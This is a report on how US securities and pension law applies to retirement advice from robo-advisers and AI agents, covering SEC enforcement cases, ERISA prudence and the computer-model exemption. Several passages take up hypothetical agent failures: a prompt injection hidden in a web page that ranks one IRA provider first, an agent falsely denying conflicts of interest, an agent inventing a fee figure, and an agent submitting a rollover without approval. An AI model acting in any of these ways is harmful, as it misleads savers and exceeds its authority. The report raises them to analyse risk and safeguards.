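The next two cases involve human advisers who were selling managed accounts to retirement savers. The cases are relevant to AI agents because a deployer can give an agent much the same incentive that these advisers had.

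Empower, which describes itself as the second-largest US recordkeeper, employed advisers who met workers one to one. The SEC's *In the Matter of Empower Advisory Group, LLC and Empower Financial Services* (2025) covers the advisers who worked with state and local government employees from July 2019 to the end of 2022. ERISA does not cover government plans, so these savers relied more on securities law.

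Some of the advisers had a yearly goal for how much money they enrolled in Empower's managed account service. The goal made up 25% to 35% of their performance targets, which affected their raises and a bonus generally set at $11,500. Some advisers discussed only the managed account and never mentioned cheaper options. Some told savers that they earned a salary and no commission, and in the worst cases said that enrolment would not affect their pay.

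Empower's brochure said at one point that its representatives "may be indirectly compensated" for enrolling savers. The SEC objected to "may" because some representatives were already earning more for enrolling them. Empower's advisory company violated section 206(2). Its brokerage company violated Regulation Best Interest, partly because it had taken no steps to reduce the conflict of interest. Together, the companies paid $5.99 million into a fund for affected savers, including about $4.5 million in fees and interest.

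Empower also removed the enrolment goal and added an algorithmic tool to help savers judge whether the managed account was worth paying for. The SEC took these changes into account when it accepted the settlement. The firm still collects a fee when a saver enrols, so the tool also needs checking.

Vanguard settled on the same day, 29 August 2025. The SEC (2025) found that from August 2020 to December 2023 Vanguard had rewarded advisers with bonuses, raises and sometimes promotions for persuading clients to join and stay in its Personal Advisor Services programme. One brochure mentioned a possible bonus, but two other documents stated that the advisers received no additional compensation. Vanguard paid a $19.5 million penalty.

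In both cases, the firm's pay system was evidence of the incentive. If a deployer chose between versions of an agent using a score that gave 30% weight to the amount of money enrolled, it would build Empower's conflict into its software.

### Disclosure or the quality of advice?

The table groups the cases by their main fault. Its last column gives a judgement on whether the firm could have avoided the main charge by describing the same conduct accurately.

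| Case | Main fault | Who or what gave the advice | Sum | Would accurate disclosure have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwab (2022) | Undisclosed conflict | Robo-adviser | $187 million | Probably |
| Ally (2026) | Undisclosed conflict | Robo-adviser | $500,000 | Probably |
| Vanguard (2025) | Undisclosed conflict | **Human advisers** | $19.5 million | Probably |
| Empower (2025) | Undisclosed conflict | **Human advisers** | $5.99 million | Not entirely; the broker also had to reduce the conflict |
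| Wealthfront (2018) | Broken promise | Robo-adviser | $250,000 | Yes |
| Betterment (2023) | Broken promise, defective code | Robo-adviser | $9 million | Mostly, though not for errors it had yet to find |
| Hedgeable (2018) | False marketing | Robo-adviser | $80,000 | Yes |
| Delphia (2024) | False marketing | Adviser claiming to use AI | $225,000 | Yes |
| Global Predictions (2024) | False marketing | Adviser claiming to use AI | $175,000 | Yes |
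| AXA Rosenberg (2011) | Defective code, concealed | Quantitative model | $242 million | In part |
| Two Sigma (2025) | Known weakness left open | Quantitative models | $90 million, plus $165 million repaid | No |

Most of these cases are about disclosure. Schwab's case is the best evidence for this. The SEC had the firm's own analysis showing that the cash was usually bad for clients, but charged it with failing to tell them rather than with giving poor advice. The SEC brought the same kind of charge against Ally without finding any loss, so it did not need to show that the advice was poor.

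Two Sigma is the clearest exception, because telling clients that staff could tamper with the models would not have been a reasonable substitute for stopping the tampering. But the case was about how the firm protected its models. The SEC did not examine whether a particular investment suited a particular client, and that question was not the main issue in any of the 11 cases.

The SEC settled with Two Sigma a few days before a change of administration. Under Paul Atkins, all but one of the SEC's fiduciary cases have rested on disclosure rather than the wider duty of care. Stradley Ronon also notes that the SEC explained only briefly, and without a calculation, why Ally's omission was material. A vendor accused of a small bias might therefore fight the charge.

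The SEC has brought few cases about care partly because they are harder to prove than cases about false statements. It can show that a statement is false by comparing it with the facts, but to show that advice was careless, it has to reconstruct what a competent adviser would have found out and recommended at the time, often for thousands of clients with different needs. The small number of cases about care may only reflect this difficulty, so it doesn't show that automated advice has generally been good.

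### Which failures of an agent would fit a charge

If a vendor registered as an adviser and hid the income it earned on the saver's $120,000, it would be in much the same position as Schwab and Ally, even though a language model wrote the recommendation.

Promises about an agent's behavior are riskier than promises about conventional software. Once Wealthfront had programmed a check for wash sales, the check would run every time, but an agent told to make the same check may skip it in some conversations. A vendor that advertises that its agent checks "all" accounts would be making a false statement if the agent missed 3% of them, and Wealthfront's case suggests that the SEC might not dismiss an error of that size.

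Betterment's case would apply fairly directly to a vendor that replaced its model with a cheaper one. If the vendor had told savers that the agent reviewed their portfolios daily, and the new version did so every other day, the vendor would have to update that statement. It is less clear what the vendor would have to disclose if the new version kept the same schedule but were somewhat more likely to recommend rollovers.

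An agent can also make false statements that nobody at the firm wrote. Suppose a saver asks whether the vendor gains from the recommendation, and the agent answers that it has no conflicts of interest, as some of Empower's advisers told savers. The SEC could treat the answer as the firm's own statement, and its case would be particularly strong if the vendor had seen similar answers in testing and released the agent anyway. A registered adviser must also keep its written communications about recommendations. Wealthfront failed to keep some of its Twitter messages, and a vendor that deleted its agent's conversations could face the same charge.

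Other failures have no close match in these cases:

- **Careless advice without a conflict.** An agent might recommend a rollover without asking what the old plan charges. If the vendor gained nothing from the rollover and had never promised that the agent would ask, the SEC would have to rely on the duty of care.
- **Inconsistent advice.** An agent might tell two savers in identical positions to hold very different amounts in shares. Neither answer need contain a false statement, and each might be defensible by itself.
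- **A bias nobody has measured.** AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma both got into trouble for what they did after employees had found a problem. A vendor that never tested its agent might have nothing to conceal.

The third gap gives vendors a reason not to test. The SEC could argue that registered advisers must have compliance policies reasonably designed to prevent violations, and that a policy without testing is not reasonable for software this unpredictable. That argument seems sound and resembles the SEC's complaint about AXA Rosenberg's procedures, but the SEC has not yet used it against the vendor of an AI agent.

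Regulation Best Interest also has a gap. It requires a broker to reduce conflicts that give a "natural person" working for it an incentive to put the broker's interest ahead of the customer's. Empower's brokerage company broke this requirement through its advisers' bonuses. An AI agent is not a natural person, so a broker that tuned one to enrol as many savers as possible could argue that the requirement did not apply. The broker would still have to disclose its own conflicts and meet the rule's separate duty of care.

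Every case in the table also involved a registered adviser. None of the firms argued in its defense that it only supplied a general-purpose tool, an argument the developer of an outside agent would probably make.

### What examiners are looking for now

SEC staff inspect far more firms than the agency charges, and they can raise problems with advice that never become cases. On 23 October 2026, the SEC (2026) announced its examination priorities for the fiscal year that began on 1 October. The priorities cover more than 34,000 registered firms and other bodies. According to a disclaimer in the SEC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Examination Priorities* (2026), they represent staff views and create no new obligations.

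The SEC's new exam priorities address the quality of advice more directly than most of the enforcement cases do. *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026) reports that examiners will check whether an investment's costs, volatility, time horizon and ease of sale fit the client's profile and objectives. They will also look at how advisers manage clients' cash and whether financial incentives affect their advice. They will review brokers' recommendations to roll over retirement savings, including whether the broker considered costs and reasonable alternatives. An examiner applying these checks to the saver's $400,000 would have to ask why the agent had not found out what the old plan charged.

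The SEC's 2027 exam priorities refer to AI as "super intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use the term, according to Hunter (2026) in *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities*. The 2026 priorities covered the accuracy of firms' disclosures about automated tools, their supervision of those tools, and whether advice driven by algorithms was suitable, according to O'Melveny. Hunter reports that the 2027 list puts more weight on threats from other people's AI, such as a deepfake voicemail that tells an employee to wire money. Examiners can still review an agent's recommendations under the general heading of investment advice, but the list gives them less reason to do so.

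Examiners also plan to use AI. This could matter a great deal for agents because they leave a written record of every conversation. Software could search millions of these records for statements that contradict the firm's brochure, while a person could read only a few hundred. Judging whether each recommendation suited the saver would be much harder, so better tools might produce even more cases about disclosure.

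InvestmentNews' *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (2026) reports that SEC examiners have been asking firms how they train and supervise staff who use AI. A firm that receives a letter listing deficiencies typically has 30 days to respond, according to Morrison Foerster, and examiners can refer serious problems to the enforcement division.

That division has been bringing fewer cases. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports 348 actions and about $1.1 billion for the fiscal year ending in September 2026, a further decline. The SEC's leaders say they do not measure success by these numbers. The SEC does not appear to have brought any case over advice from an AI agent. Ally, the only 2026 robo-adviser case described here, involved a fixed 30% that people at the firm had chosen.

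Regulators examine only registered firms. A robo-adviser can expect examiners to ask how it chose its portfolios, but a developer that has not registered as an adviser or a broker would not be examined, even if thousands of savers ask its assistant about rollovers.

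## What care and prudence require of an agent's process

An agent with no conflicts of interest can still give careless advice. The SEC and the courts judge care mainly by process, so what the agent did before giving advice matters more than how the investments later performed.

### The SEC's standard for careful advice

The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) divides an adviser's duty of care into three parts: giving advice in the client's best interest, seeking best execution of trades, and monitoring over the course of the relationship.

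The adviser must start by making a reasonable inquiry into at least a retail client's financial situation, financial sophistication, investment experience and goals. A comprehensive plan generally also requires the client's income, debts, marital and tax status, and insurance. The adviser can normally rely on what the client reports, and is not at fault if the client misled it. An agent with linked accounts will know a saver's balances better than most human advisers do, but it will have to ask about a spouse's pension or a plan to move house.

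The adviser also needs a reasonable belief that its advice is in the client's best interest. It must investigate an investment well enough to avoid relying on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. Cost is one of many factors it must consider, along with others such as liquidity, volatility, time horizon and exit costs. An adviser may recommend a more expensive investment if other factors justify it, and it breaches its duty if it recommends the cheapest without considering them. A vendor therefore can't satisfy the duty just by programming its agent to choose the fund with the lowest fee.

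The SEC treats a rollover recommendation as advice about account type, which the duty of care also covers. The adviser should consider every type of account it offers and tell the client if none is in the client's best interest. An agent must therefore be able to conclude that the saver should leave the $400,000 where it is.

An adviser that chooses the broker is responsible for best execution. It must seek the most favourable total cost or proceeds in the circumstances, which may not mean the lowest commission. If the saver's $280,000 of purchases in a single rollover went through at prices 0.1% worse than necessary, the saver would lose only $280. If an agent replaced all $280,000 of investments every month with the same shortfall, the saver would lose $3,360 a year on the purchases alone.

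How closely an adviser must monitor depends on the relationship. A client who pays a percentage of assets every year can expect a lot of monitoring, while an adviser who charges once for a single plan probably has no duty to monitor at all. A monthly subscription to a chat assistant falls in between. The vendor could argue that the assistant only answers when asked, but that argument is less convincing if the assistant stores the saver's goals and comments on the portfolio every month.

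An adviser in an ongoing relationship with a client may have to ask new questions when circumstances change. The SEC's examples are a new tax law, and learning that the client has retired or that their marital status has changed. An agent that reads a saver's bank account could detect retirement when the pay cheques stop. A vendor that gave its agent this access would have trouble arguing later that it didn't know the saver had retired.

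Some in the industry doubt that the Advisers Act supports all of this. The SEC proposed an explicit suitability rule in 1994 but never adopted it. In its comments on the 2019 draft, the law firm Dechert questioned whether the duty of care had enough legal support. The SEC replied that suitability had long been part of an adviser's fiduciary duty.

### From questionnaires to conversations

On 23 February 2017, SEC staff published guidance for robo-advisers that offered suggestions rather than rules (SEC, 2017). Many of these firms chose a portfolio mainly or entirely from a client's answers to an online questionnaire, according to Willkie's *SEC Division of Investment Management Issues Guidance Update for Robo-Advisers* (2017). The staff wanted firms to consider whether the answers gave them enough information to judge suitability, whether the questions were clear, and whether the firm had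 done anything about inconsistent answers (Lowenstein Sandler, 2017). The staff also suggested design features such as pop-up boxes, according to COMPLY's *SEC Issues Regulatory Compliance Guidance for Online Robo-Advisers*.

A firm that uses a questionnaire asks every saver the same questions, so it can check once whether they are sufficient. An agent decides what to ask in each conversation. It can explain "volatility" to a saver who doesn't understand the word, which most forms do badly, but it may also skip an important question.

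Contradictions are also harder to catch in conversation than on a form, where two answers can be checked against each other. A saver might write in March that they can't afford to lose any of this money, and in June that they want more shares to make up for lost time. An agent may follow the later message without mentioning the earlier one.

A vendor can have the agent hold the conversation while ordinary software keeps a list of required facts. If a fact is missing or two answers conflict, the software blocks the recommendation and has the agent ask the saver about it.

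### Prudence under ERISA

While money stays in a 401(k), ERISA requires any fiduciary that manages it or gives advice about it to act with the care of "a prudent man acting in a like capacity and familiar with such matters". The fiduciary must therefore perform as well as someone who knows the subject, and good intentions do not excuse it if it falls short.

The Department of Labor's *Fiduciary Duties in Selecting Designated Investment Alternatives* (2026), a proposed rule, collects appeals court decisions on how to apply this standard. A 1990 decision held that the duty "requires prudence, not prescience". Courts look at whether the fiduciary used appropriate methods to investigate, given what was known at the time. A 1979 regulation requires the fiduciary to consider the facts it knows or should know are relevant, to act accordingly, and to compare the investment's risks and possible gains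 with those of reasonably available alternatives.

The "should know" standard could be stricter for an agent than for a human adviser. A court might forgive a human for overlooking one line in 200 pages of plan documents but be less forgiving of software that can read them all in seconds.

The duty of prudence also continues after an investment is chosen. In *Tibble v. Edison International* (2015), workers complained that their 401(k) offered retail-priced funds when cheaper versions of the same funds were available. Edison had added some of the retail-priced funds more than six years before the lawsuit, too long ago for the workers to challenge the original choice. The Supreme Court held unanimously that fiduciaries have a separate, continuing duty to monitor investments and remove imprudent ones, so the workers could sue over a more recent failure to do so.

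In *Hughes v. Northwestern University* (2022), the Supreme Court held, again unanimously, that offering good investment options does not excuse a fiduciary for also offering bad ones. A lower court had dismissed the case partly because the university's plans included the cheap index funds that the workers wanted. The Supreme Court also told courts to respect the "range of reasonable judgments" open to a fiduciary. By analogy, a vendor could not defend its agent's poor recommendation just by showing that the agent had listed a better choice further down the page.

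Workers who sue usually have to describe a flawed process without having seen it. In *Anderson v. Intel*, the Supreme Court will decide whether a complaint about a fund's poor performance must compare the fund with a "meaningful benchmark". The Department of Labor (2026) filed a brief supporting Intel in July. According to Sidley's *ERISA Litigation Update* (2026), Marsha Berzon, an appeals judge in the case, emphasised that workers can also rely on circumstantial facts about the process. Such facts could matter a great deal in cases about agents, because a portfolio tailored to one saver has no obvious benchmark. For example, a transcript in which the agent never asks about fees is good evidence of a flawed process.

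### Working through the $400,000 rollover

For the saver aged 58, the agent should begin by asking for facts that the linked accounts don't show. The most valuable may be the date the saver left the job, because a rollover could forfeit their exception from the 10% tax on early withdrawals. A saver who had that exception, rolled over everything and then withdrew $30,000 before age 59½ could owe an extra $3,000. The agent should also ask about spending plans, a spouse's savings, plan loans and any shares of the former employer held in the plan. Those shares can qualify for favourable tax treatment, which a rollover would end.

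An agent typically fails here because it is missing a fact. A language model can write a confident recommendation from incomplete information, and the saver may not notice that the departure date was missing.

Next, the agent has to compare the alternatives. The saver could leave the money in the old plan, move it to a new employer's plan that accepts it, roll it into an IRA, withdraw it, or combine these. Leaving $30,000 in the old plan until 59½ and rolling over the rest would avoid the $3,000 tax, if the plan allows partial withdrawals. The agent also has to compare the options for holding cash. Many 401(k)s offer a stable value fund, a low-risk fund that is backed by insurance contracts and generally isn't available in an IRA.

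If the agent searches the web for these options, it may read a page with a hidden instruction, such as white text on a white background telling AI systems to rank one IRA provider first. Foley's *Cybersecurity in the Age of AI* warns that attackers could manipulate the AI tools used in benefits administration into giving incorrect information, and that these attacks can be hard to detect. A vendor can reduce the risk by having the agent check every important fact against an official document.

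Costs come next. Suppose the vendor charges 0.25% of the IRA, and the funds it picks charge 0.08%. The old plan costs 0.40% in total. Before that charge, its money market fund yields 2 percentage points more than the vendor's bank pays.

| Yearly cost | Stay in the 401(k) | Roll over to the IRA |
|---|---|---|
| Plan or advisory fee | $1,600 | $1,000 |
| Fund fees on $280,000 | Included above | $224 |
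| Interest lost on $120,000 in cash | None | $2,400 |
| Total | $1,600 | $3,624 |

The IRA costs $2,024 a year more when lost interest is included, but an agent that compared only the published fees would find it $376 a year cheaper. The result could change if the IRA offered a good money market fund, so the agent has to compare complete arrangements.

An agent that can't find the old plan's charges may invent a plausible figure, such as 0.90%, and present it as the plan's own. The old plan would then seem to cost $3,600 a year, only $24 less than the IRA, when the real difference is $2,024. Plans have to send participants a fee notice every year, so the agent can ask the saver for it. If the saver can't find the notice, the agent should label its figure as an estimate.

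The agent may apply an outdated tax rule. Laws passed in 2019 and 2022 raised the age at which people must start withdrawing from traditional accounts. That age is 75 for this saver, but many older sources give 70½ or 72. The agent should look up each rule it relies on and record when it did so.

The agent should write down its reasons before the saver decides, because an explanation written after a complaint is much weaker evidence of the agent's reasoning. The record needs to include the facts the agent used and their sources, the alternatives it rejected, and the calculation.

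An agent that can carry out the rollover might exceed its authority. If it chose a payment to the saver instead of a direct rollover, the old plan would withhold $80,000 for tax. A saver who could not replace that amount in time would owe income tax on it, and possibly the 10% tax. The old plan might refuse to take the money back. The vendor should limit the agent's permissions so that it cannot submit the form without the saver's approval, even if it misunderstands its instructions.

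Some later events should trigger a review, such as the saver retiring, marrying or reaching 59½, or the bank cutting its interest rate. A change of model should also trigger one, because a new version may give different advice on the same facts. The vendor could rerun past cases on the new version and contact savers whose recommendation has changed. This contact would usually come too late to reverse a completed rollover, but the saver could still change the investments.

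### FINRA's warnings about agents

FINRA has given brokers more specific guidance on AI. Its 2026 oversight report, released on 9 December 2025, has a new section on generative AI, according to Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms’ Use of GenAI* (2025). Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) says the monitoring FINRA describes includes keeping logs of prompts and outputs, recording which model version the firm used and when, and having people check regularly for errors and bias. An investigator could use such logs to find out whether the agent had ever seen the old plan's fee notice.

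FINRA also warns that agents may act without human approval or exceed their authority, and that their multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace. Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, repeats these warnings in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* and adds that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. Ruppert also lists the risk that a general-purpose agent may not know enough about a specialised field. For example, an assistant could easily know a lot about investing but very little about one employer's plan.

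According to Ruppert, FINRA intends its rules to be technology neutral, and his post creates no new requirements. However, Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) concludes that a broker's duties to supervise and keep records change materially once AI can act as well as generate text. None of this binds a developer that isn't a broker.

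### What an employer should examine

An employer that adds an agent to its 401(k) must choose and monitor the vendor prudently. Bloomberg Government's *How Will AI Shock Retirement Plans and Their Fiduciaries?* (2026) argues that employers used to ask whether a vendor was competent and reasonably priced, and must now also ask whether its system is explainable, auditable and suitably limited. Employers therefore need to learn what data the developer trained the model on, how the vendor checks accuracy, and what happens in unusual cases. Employers that join a pooled plan, in which a provider runs one plan for many firms, must still choose and monitor that provider.

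A small employer can't inspect a model, but it could ask the vendor to run 20 test cases based on the employer's plan, including several in which a departing worker should clearly leave the money in the plan. If the agent recommends a rollover in those cases, the employer has found an important flaw at little cost.

Foley recommends that the contract also include audit rights, limits on how the vendor uses data, security testing, and oversight of subcontractors. If a vendor builds its agent on another company's model, that company is a subcontractor supplying the core of the product. Because *Tibble* confirmed a duty to monitor, an employer should also want notice before the model changes. Otherwise, the version advising its workers may no longer be the one it approved.

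Foley advises employers to document their decisions and the information behind them. Bloomberg Government relays a warning that AI-generated records of committee meetings may contain mistakes and that workers who sue may be able to obtain them, so minutes written by a person are safer.

The Department of Labor does not appear to have issued guidance on AI for ERISA fiduciaries. Its voluntary principles from 2024 mostly concern workers' welfare, according to Alera Group's *What the DOL’s AI Guidance Means for Plan Sponsors* (2024). Its cybersecurity guidance is more useful because it treats protecting workers' data as part of prudence. But the department may not prioritize employers that carelessly pick a bad agent. Bricker's *A Shift in the DOL’s ERISA Enforcement Priorities* describes an April 2026 bulletin under which investigators will concentrate on meaningful harm, especially where there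 is bad faith.

On 8 December 2026 the department finalised its latest statement on prudence, a rule about choosing funds for a 401(k) menu. Almazora (2026), in *DOL finalizes 401(k) rule easing path to private market investments*, reports that employers will be deemed prudent if they weigh six factors (performance, fees, liquidity, valuation, benchmark and complexity) and then make and act on a reasonable judgment. The rule concerns funds, so an employer could not use it to defend its choice of an agent. It also excludes brokerage windows, which let workers buy investments outside the menu and would give an agent the most freedom.

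### Can a decision nobody can explain be prudent?

The opacity that makes a language model's biases hard to disclose also makes its care hard to prove.

One view is that good records and test results should be enough to show prudence. Courts look at how a fiduciary investigated, and an agent's log can show this in more detail than a human adviser's notes. Human advisers can't fully explain their own judgment either, and may reconstruct their reasons afterwards. Testing an agent before release also avoids hindsight, the main objection to judging an adviser by market returns. Regulators have tolerated complex models before. The SEC penalised AXA Rosenberg for concealing an error and Two Sigma for loose controls on access to its models, not for using models that were hard to explain.

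The argument for requiring reasons starts with the words "act accordingly" in the 1979 regulation. They mean that a fiduciary's choice has to follow from its analysis, which is hard to show if nobody knows how the two are connected. Almazora reports that the department left "act accordingly" out of its March 2026 proposal but restored it in the final rule.

The Department of Labor has long expected fiduciaries to understand what they buy. In a 1996 letter on derivatives, it told them to obtain enough information to do so, including simulations of how the investment would perform under stress where appropriate. Under the 2026 proposal, a fiduciary without the necessary knowledge had to hire independent advisers, according to ThinkAdvisor's *New DOL Safe Harbor Proposal Opens Door for Alternative Investments in 401(k)s* (2026). An agent that is right for 97% of savers may still be wrong for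 a particular saver, who can't tell unless the agent explains its reasons.

Courts already have a test for fiduciaries who rely on human experts. In *Howard v. Shay* (1996), a federal appeals court held that a fiduciary must investigate the expert's qualifications, give the expert complete and accurate information, and make sure that relying on the advice is reasonably justified. In *Donovan v. Cunningham* (1983), another appeals court warned that getting an independent appraisal does not by itself satisfy a fiduciary's duties. Fiduciaries have to read the expert's report and question its assumptions, but they don't have to know how the expert's mind works.

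The first two requirements are fairly easy to apply to an agent. Test results for the current version can stand in for qualifications, and the vendor can check that the agent has the facts about the saver. Justified reliance is harder to establish because someone has to assess the recommendation itself. An employer can hire an independent consultant to examine a sample of cases, but a vendor that offers a chat assistant directly to savers is relying on its own product.

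Suppose an agent keeps 30% of a saver's money, or $120,000, in cash. If its record shows that the saver expects to spend $40,000 a year for three years before a pension starts, anyone can check that the cash covers that spending without knowing how the model reached its decision. But if the record shows only that similar savers did well with 30%, nobody can tell whether this saver needs it. A fiduciary that accepted that reason would be relying on the agent more than courts let fiduciaries rely on an appraiser.

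An opaque model can be part of a prudent process if its recommendations come with reasons that a competent person, or separate software, can check against the facts. Testing and logs may well be enough for small trades that keep a portfolio within limits the saver has approved. But someone should check the reasons for a $400,000 rollover before the money is transferred, because the saver can't easily reverse it.

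## The statutory test for computerised retirement advice

Under one ERISA rule, an outside expert must approve advice software before savers use it. Congress created the rule in the Pension Protection Act of 2006, and the Labor Department added the details in 2011. It was not written with language models in mind, but it is probably the closest thing in US law to a specification for an automated retirement adviser.

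### Why Congress made an exception

The companies best placed to advise workers about a 401(k) often sold the funds on its menu. If one of them gave a worker fiduciary advice and the worker then bought its fund, collecting the extra fee would usually violate ERISA's bans on self-dealing. The Department of Labor estimated in the preamble to its final rule, *Investment Advice—Participants and Beneficiaries* (2011), that mistakes such as poor diversification and badly timed trades cost savers more than $114 billion in 2010. It attributed savers' lack of professional advice partly to the bans.

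Congress offered firms with conflicts of interest two ways to advise on 401(k)s and IRAs. The first is "fee levelling", under which the adviser's pay cannot vary with the investments a saver picks. The second allows the pay to vary, but all the advice must come from a computer model that an independent expert has certified. Either way, the exemption covers the advice, the resulting trades and the adviser's fees. It lifts only the self-dealing bans, so a firm advising on a 401(k) still owes the duty of prudence.

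### What the model must do

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *29 CFR 2550.408g-1*, the model must:

1. apply generally accepted investment theories that consider the past risks and returns of different asset classes (broad types of investment, such as shares or bonds);
2. take into account the fees and expenses of the investments it recommends;
3. appropriately weight the factors it uses to estimate future returns;
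4. ask for the saver's age, time horizon, risk tolerance, current investments, other assets or income, and preferences, and use whatever the saver provides;
5. use appropriate objective criteria to build portfolios from the plan's options;
6. avoid inappropriately favouring investments that the adviser or its close business partners offer, or that earn them more;
7. consider all the options on the plan's menu without giving any of them inappropriate weight.

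The department left "generally accepted" undefined. Commenters agreed on little except modern portfolio theory, and officials worried that a fixed list would stop advisers from adopting better methods.

The condition on weighting is a compromise. A 2010 draft would have barred models from ranking one fund above a similar one based on any factor that "cannot confidently be expected to persist", such as good past returns. Some commenters objected that only fees would pass that test. Others warned that an adviser could favour its own funds by giving past returns too much weight. The final rule allows models to use a fund's record but leaves the expert to judge how much weight is too much.

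The list of questions omits the need for ready cash, which matters for the saver with $400,000. Commenters had asked the department to add it. A model may include the question, and a prudent adviser would ask it, but the exemption does not require it.

### The expert, the auditor and the paperwork

The expert must certify in writing that the model meets all seven conditions, and state the methods it used to determine this and whether anyone restricted the testing. The expert cannot be the model's developer or get more than 10% of its annual revenue from the adviser. If the adviser changes the model in a way that may affect its compliance, the adviser must get a new certificate before using the new version.

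A separate auditor checks the arrangement every year. The auditor may examine a sample of the advice, but the Department of Labor expects a larger sample if there is a pattern of failures. The department does not accept a review limited to the firm's internal policies. The employer gets the auditor's report. For IRAs, the adviser can put the report on its website, and must send it to the department if the auditor finds a violation.

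The employer, or the owner of an IRA, must authorise the arrangement. Before first advising a saver, the adviser must give them clear written notice of its fees and affiliations, how it will use their data, and its status as a fiduciary. The adviser must keep records for at least six years and has the burden of proving that it met every condition. If it fails to meet a condition on one transaction, it loses the exemption for that transaction, but if it has a pattern of failures, it loses the exemption for all its advice during the period of those failures, which could lead to large excise taxes.

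### The older SunAmerica route

Five years before Congress acted, the Department of Labor had approved another way for a firm with a conflict of interest to use a computer model. SunAmerica, a financial services group, had applied for an exemption so that it could provide portfolios to workers whose 401(k)s held SunAmerica funds. The department replied in *Advisory Opinion 2001-09A* (2001) that the proposal would not violate the bans on self-dealing, so no exemption was needed.

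Their reason was that SunAmerica would not control the advice. A financial expert independent of the firm would develop the method and have the final say over it. The programmers would have no affiliation with SunAmerica, and the firm could not change the program's output. SunAmerica might earn more if the portfolios held its funds, but it would not be using its fiduciary authority to make that happen. Its payments to the expert would not depend on the recommendations or exceed 5% of the expert's gross income. SunAmerica still had to select and monitor the expert prudently, without considering which expert's methods would bring it more fees.

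A firm using the 2006 exemption can build and run the model itself, but must pay outsiders to certify and audit it. A firm following SunAmerica avoids both requirements but gives up control of the model. The SunAmerica opinion also covers a service that implements the portfolio automatically, whereas the 2006 exemption requires the saver to direct each trade. But the opinion depends on the facts SunAmerica presented, so a firm with a different arrangement cannot be sure of the same answer.

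A vendor that builds its agent on another company's language model might claim that the model's developer is its independent expert. This claim is weak if the vendor writes the system prompt and chooses the agent's tools, because both can change the advice. To follow SunAmerica closely, the vendor would have to let an outside financial expert control the prompt, the tools and the choice of model. The vendor itself could supply only facts about the saver.

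### An optimiser with a conversational front end

The vendor could put a language model in front of an optimiser, an ordinary program that calculates a portfolio from a fixed list of facts and always gives the same answer for the same facts. The vendor would use the language model to collect the facts through questions, fill in the list and explain the result. An expert could certify the optimiser much as experts certify older programs, by reading its formulas and checking that changing which funds belong to the vendor doesn't change its choices.

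The main danger is that the language model at the front end will give advice of its own. Under the regulation, the certified model must generate all the advice in the arrangement. If the saver calls the portfolio too risky and the front end suggests moving $20,000 into cash, it is giving advice that no expert has certified. A front end that recommended the vendor's managed account would also be giving advice, because the department treats an individual recommendation of an investment manager the same as an individual recommendation of a fund.

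The vendor can reduce this danger by having the front end turn each objection into a new fact, such as a lower tolerance for risk, and run the optimiser again. Ordinary software can then display the recommendation. The saver should also confirm the facts the front end has recorded, because even a flawless optimiser will produce the wrong portfolio if the retirement age is wrong.

The expert would still have to test the front end to some extent, because one of the model's required functions is to request the saver's information, and here the language model performs that function.

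### An agent that chooses the investments itself

The regulation does not define "computer model" or require identical answers to identical facts, so an agent that chooses investments without an optimiser is not automatically excluded. But its vendor would struggle to prove that the agent met the conditions.

| Condition | Optimiser with a conversational front end | Free-running agent |
|---|---|---|
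| Accepted theory and past returns | Expert can read the formulas | The theory it cites may not be what drove its choice |
| Fees | Built into the calculation | It may overlook or invent a fee |
| Saver's information | Software can block advice until the list is complete | It may skip a question |
| Objective criteria | Written in the code | Hard to demonstrate |
| No inappropriate favouring | Expert can check the code and run tests | Tests can measure a bias but cannot rule one out |
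| All the plan's options | The program scores each one | It can read the whole menu but may prefer familiar names |
| New certificates | Needed when the formulas or questions change | Potentially needed for any change to the model, prompt or tools |
| Disclosures | A fixed document | A fixed document, which the agent might contradict |
| Audit and records | Feasible | Feasible, and full conversation logs would help |
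| Trades only at the saver's direction | Feasible | Not if it trades on its own |

The regulation lets the expert choose the methods, so certifying the agent on statistical evidence, such as the results of 10,000 test cases, seems acceptable. But the expert must certify that the model meets the conditions, and certifying that it usually meets them is not enough.

Suppose the agent ignores fund fees in 2% of its recommendations. If it makes 50,000 recommendations a year, 1,000 would fall outside the exemption. The Department of Labor does not count isolated accidents as a pattern, but it considers whether similar failures affect more than one plan and whether the adviser could have prevented them. A steady 2% failure rate that the vendor knew about could well count as a pattern, and the vendor would then lose the exemption for all 50,000.

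Frequent updates would also be expensive. The Department of Labor's *Statutory Exemption for the Provision of Investment Advice to Participants and Beneficiaries* estimated the paperwork in 2021. It assumed one new certification a year, on which a firm's lawyers would spend 25 hours plus 5 hours for each plan, or 525 hours for a firm advising 100 plans. If that firm updated its agent six times a year and each update required the same work, its lawyers would spend 3,150 hours, and the firm would also have to pay the expert's fee.

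A vendor that rents a language model would also need the developer to keep the version fixed, since the vendor cannot get a new certificate for a change it doesn't know about. New share prices should not require a new certificate, because they are only inputs. It is less clear whether one is needed when the agent takes investment ideas from the web, because a new article could change the agent's method even if nobody changed the software.

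Under a companion rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), anyone who develops or markets the computer model is a fiduciary unless one firm elects in writing to be the only fiduciary. That firm must be of a regulated type, such as a registered adviser, a bank or a broker. To avoid being a fiduciary, an AI company whose model chose the investments would want the deployer to make that election before any saver received advice.

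### Beyond the plan's menu

The model does not have to cover investments available only through a 401(k)'s brokerage window. An IRA can offer thousands of investments, and the department did not expect a model to cover them all. Mondaq's *DOL Proposes Rules on Investment Advice Exemption for 401(k) Plans and IRAs* describes the department's 2008 report to Congress, which concluded that a model for IRAs should cover the generally recognised asset classes needed for a diversified portfolio. The 2011 preamble allows a model to limit its purchase recommendations to investments the particular IRA offers, provided the saver learns of this limit beforehand.

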